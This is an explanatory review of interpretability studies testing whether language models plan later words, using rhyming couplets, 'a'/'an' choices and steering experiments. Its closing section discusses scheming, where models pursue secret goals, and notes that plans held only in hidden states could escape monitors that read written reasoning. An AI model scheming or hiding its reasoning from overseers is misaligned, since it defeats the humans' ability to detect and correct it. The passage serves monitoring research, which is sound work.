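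The sine task suggests why a model can pre-cache information that is of little use for predicting its later output. Each stored sine is a clear case of pre-caching, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variation in any later sum. Similarly, a feature that marks the start of a class definition could help a model with many later lines of code without identifying any particular token in them.

Whether future tokens can be read from a model's hidden states is therefore poor evidence for or against pre-caching. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpreted the mutual information between prompts and later path choices as "deliberate allocation of capacity toward future outputs". Their path-finding task may well require such preparation, but mutual information alone can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

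## Choosing words now to fit a later word

A model can store information about a later word without that information affecting any of the words before it. A poet who plans a rhyme also shapes the line leading up to it to suit the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a particular word or concept meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

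One test case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the representation counts as forward planning. It counts as backward planning only if it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without representing the capital.

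Backward planning requires more than pre-caching, because the representation has to stand for a specific later word and affect the words in between. The stored sines in Wu and colleagues' artificial task do neither. A model can also plan backward without pre-caching. If it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, its representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token and may be a breadcrumb.

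### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both forward and backward planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute, made of 30 million features, for part of the network and used it to trace which features contributed to each word. They then tested the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

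Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, using sound and meaning to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line no longer contained a comparison, which fits the traced mechanism, in which the "rabbit" features promoted features that lead to phrases such as "like a". In another test, suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when this was done at the line break.

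The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from the wording of individual lines, and the paper does not count how often that wording suited the new ending. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", in which the earlier words suit the ending. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", in which they suit it less well.

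Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They describe their examples as "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they don't establish how often it does.

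### "An accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning, because the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five did well when the answer needed "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

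In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and fed into features that promote "an". The researchers tested these planning features in two ways:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but almost only when it was "an".
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, including in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help.

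The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two have similar vectors. To check this, the researchers froze all the other features so that the planning features could only act on the output directly. The effects became much weaker, so much of the planning features' influence passes through intermediate features.

Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which models had to write "there is" or "there are" before the answer to a subtraction. Small models could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Larger models chose the right verb, and boosting their features for the number made the right verb more likely. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

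### Couplets in open models

In these grammatical tasks, the planned word comes straight after the next token. Couplets require planning further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3. The largest model they traced rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features marking that it was almost over directed attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieved the rhyme sound.

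The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. When the steered model completed the original and steered lines with their last words removed, it produced the new rhyme about equally often for both.

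Over shorter distances, the models sometimes adapted their wording to fit a later target word. Boosting features for "night" while a model continued a children's story sometimes produced the whole phrase "in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of steered continuations contained the target word, adapted the wording before it and stayed coherent.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present from one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with a simpler method. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 first lines of each kind and computed

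s = 1.5 × (average state for "pain" − average state for "sick")

They added s to the hidden state of a single token in a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

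To test whether the wording leads up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every". They had the model supply the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. This is good evidence of backward planning. The steered lines followed the same first lines as the ordinary ones, so the topic set by the first line cannot easily explain the new rhyme.

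They also steered the answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. But the noun may not have determined the article, because an average of whole hidden states may contain information about both.

### The last word or the line break

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this doesn't show that the model had a plan there. A model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line still has to use the word it is rhyming with. If steering makes the state at "brick" resemble the state at "pain", the model may simply rhyme with "pain" instead. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

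Ma and Rui, whose probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, found a similar pattern by patching. They took pairs of first lines with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as lines ending in "fright" and "fear". They replaced the hidden states of one line with those of the other at every layer, and counted how often the next line rhymed with the other first line instead.

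| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten other models exceeded 7% at the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of it.

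The rates come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. Ma and Rui also measured only which rhyme the model wrote, so they tested forward planning but not whether the model chose earlier words to fit that rhyme. They add that the information at the line break might influence the output only when researchers insert it artificially.

### Why the studies disagree

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test than the other teams used. To pass, a feature must represent a later token, and suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token between the two, and remove the later token from the output. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features passed, and those for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word.

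The same model did plan in some programming tasks. While writing a command to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it placed a comma partly because of a "1" that the command would need eight tokens later. Suppressing the features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same program.

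Much of the disagreement arises because the teams define a plan differently. Lindsey and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word, while the steering and patching studies of open models mostly looked for a rhyme sound. A model can encode a rhyme sound without encoding a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

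The tests of backward planning also differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only the wording of the second line to use, and even a slight preference for the rhyme could be detected. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden any small contribution from the wording. Both teams tested Qwen-3, so model family can't explain why they disagree.

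Requiring the next token to change also matters, because it excludes plans that only affect words later in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads that usually influenced the output towards the end of the line. A plan that acts this late could shape the last few words but still fail the stricter test at the line break.

The models do seem to differ in where they store the rhyme, since steering and patching give the same result for the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Current evidence suggests that many open models carry a rhyme sound forward and adjust some words to fit it. There is much less evidence that they choose a particular word when starting a line and build the whole line around it, as Haiku sometimes did.

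### A test on Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the hidden state at the line break suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit".

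The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, then added the difference between the two states to the model's state at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time.

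This is causal evidence of forward planning, but it provides little evidence about backward planning. One steered line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", begins with the same five words as the rabbit line. Other completions were barely coherent. The descriptions can also be wrong, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that mentions a white jacket that isn't in the text. The steering result is more reliable than the description because it is based on what the model wrote. But it comes from a single couplet and appears to be the only public causal test of this kind on a model released in 2026.

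### Does training reward planning?

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that next-token training can fail to teach a model to look ahead, even when the task is easy. Their example is a graph in which several paths lead out from a start node and only one reaches the goal. The model reads a list of the connections and has to write the path from start to goal. There is only one way back from the goal, so the model could trace the path backward and then write it in reverse.

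Training gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. In a method called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Once it has the correct first step, it can find almost every later node by looking up the only connection that leads onwards. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the easy later steps no longer help the model learn to do so.

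Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. In their experiments, both a transformer and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, failed on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that a wrong first step can then cause a series of errors when the model continues from its own output. Training the models to predict several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones solved the problem in some settings.

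This differs from the objection, which LeCun has also made, that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that fails this way might have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out. In the graph task, the model never learns to make the plan.

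The training signal that rewards pre-caching does not remove this problem. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the mistake does not make "accountant" harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan backwards. Reinforcement learning may strengthen that pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

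The evidence for this suggestion is indirect. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models that had been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Nainani and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma-2-2B already planned, but less effectively. But for Qwen-3, the untuned models were slightly better at choosing "an" and worse at choosing "is". None of these comparisons separates reinforcement learning from other kinds of later training.

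### Planning and scheming

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model pursues secret goals. Researchers have caught models scheming in experiments by reading their written reasoning, but a plan that exists only in hidden states would not appear there. Nainani and colleagues raise a similar concern. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they think planning ability needs monitoring because it grew with model size.

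Choosing "an" to fit a later "accountant" is very different from pursuing a hidden goal, and a method that detects one may miss the other. The experiments on articles and rhymes start from a known word and trace what led to it, but a hidden goal may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion. They say few researchers have tried this.
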